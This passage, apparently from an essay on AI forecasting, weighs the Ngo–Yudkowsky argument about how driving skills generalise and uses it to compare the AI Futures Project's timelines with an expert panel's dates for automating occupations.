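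Yudkowsky told Ngo that it would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near driving blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common (Ngo and Yudkowsky). Forecasters who think AI research resembles most other expert work in this way should lean towards the AI Futures Project's dates, while those who think each profession depends heavily on unwritten knowledge should lean towards the panel's. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn proofs and METR's report, so some members may have changed their dates since. But a general model's success in mathematics gives them little reason to move their dates by twenty years if they expect the last few occupations to take the longest.
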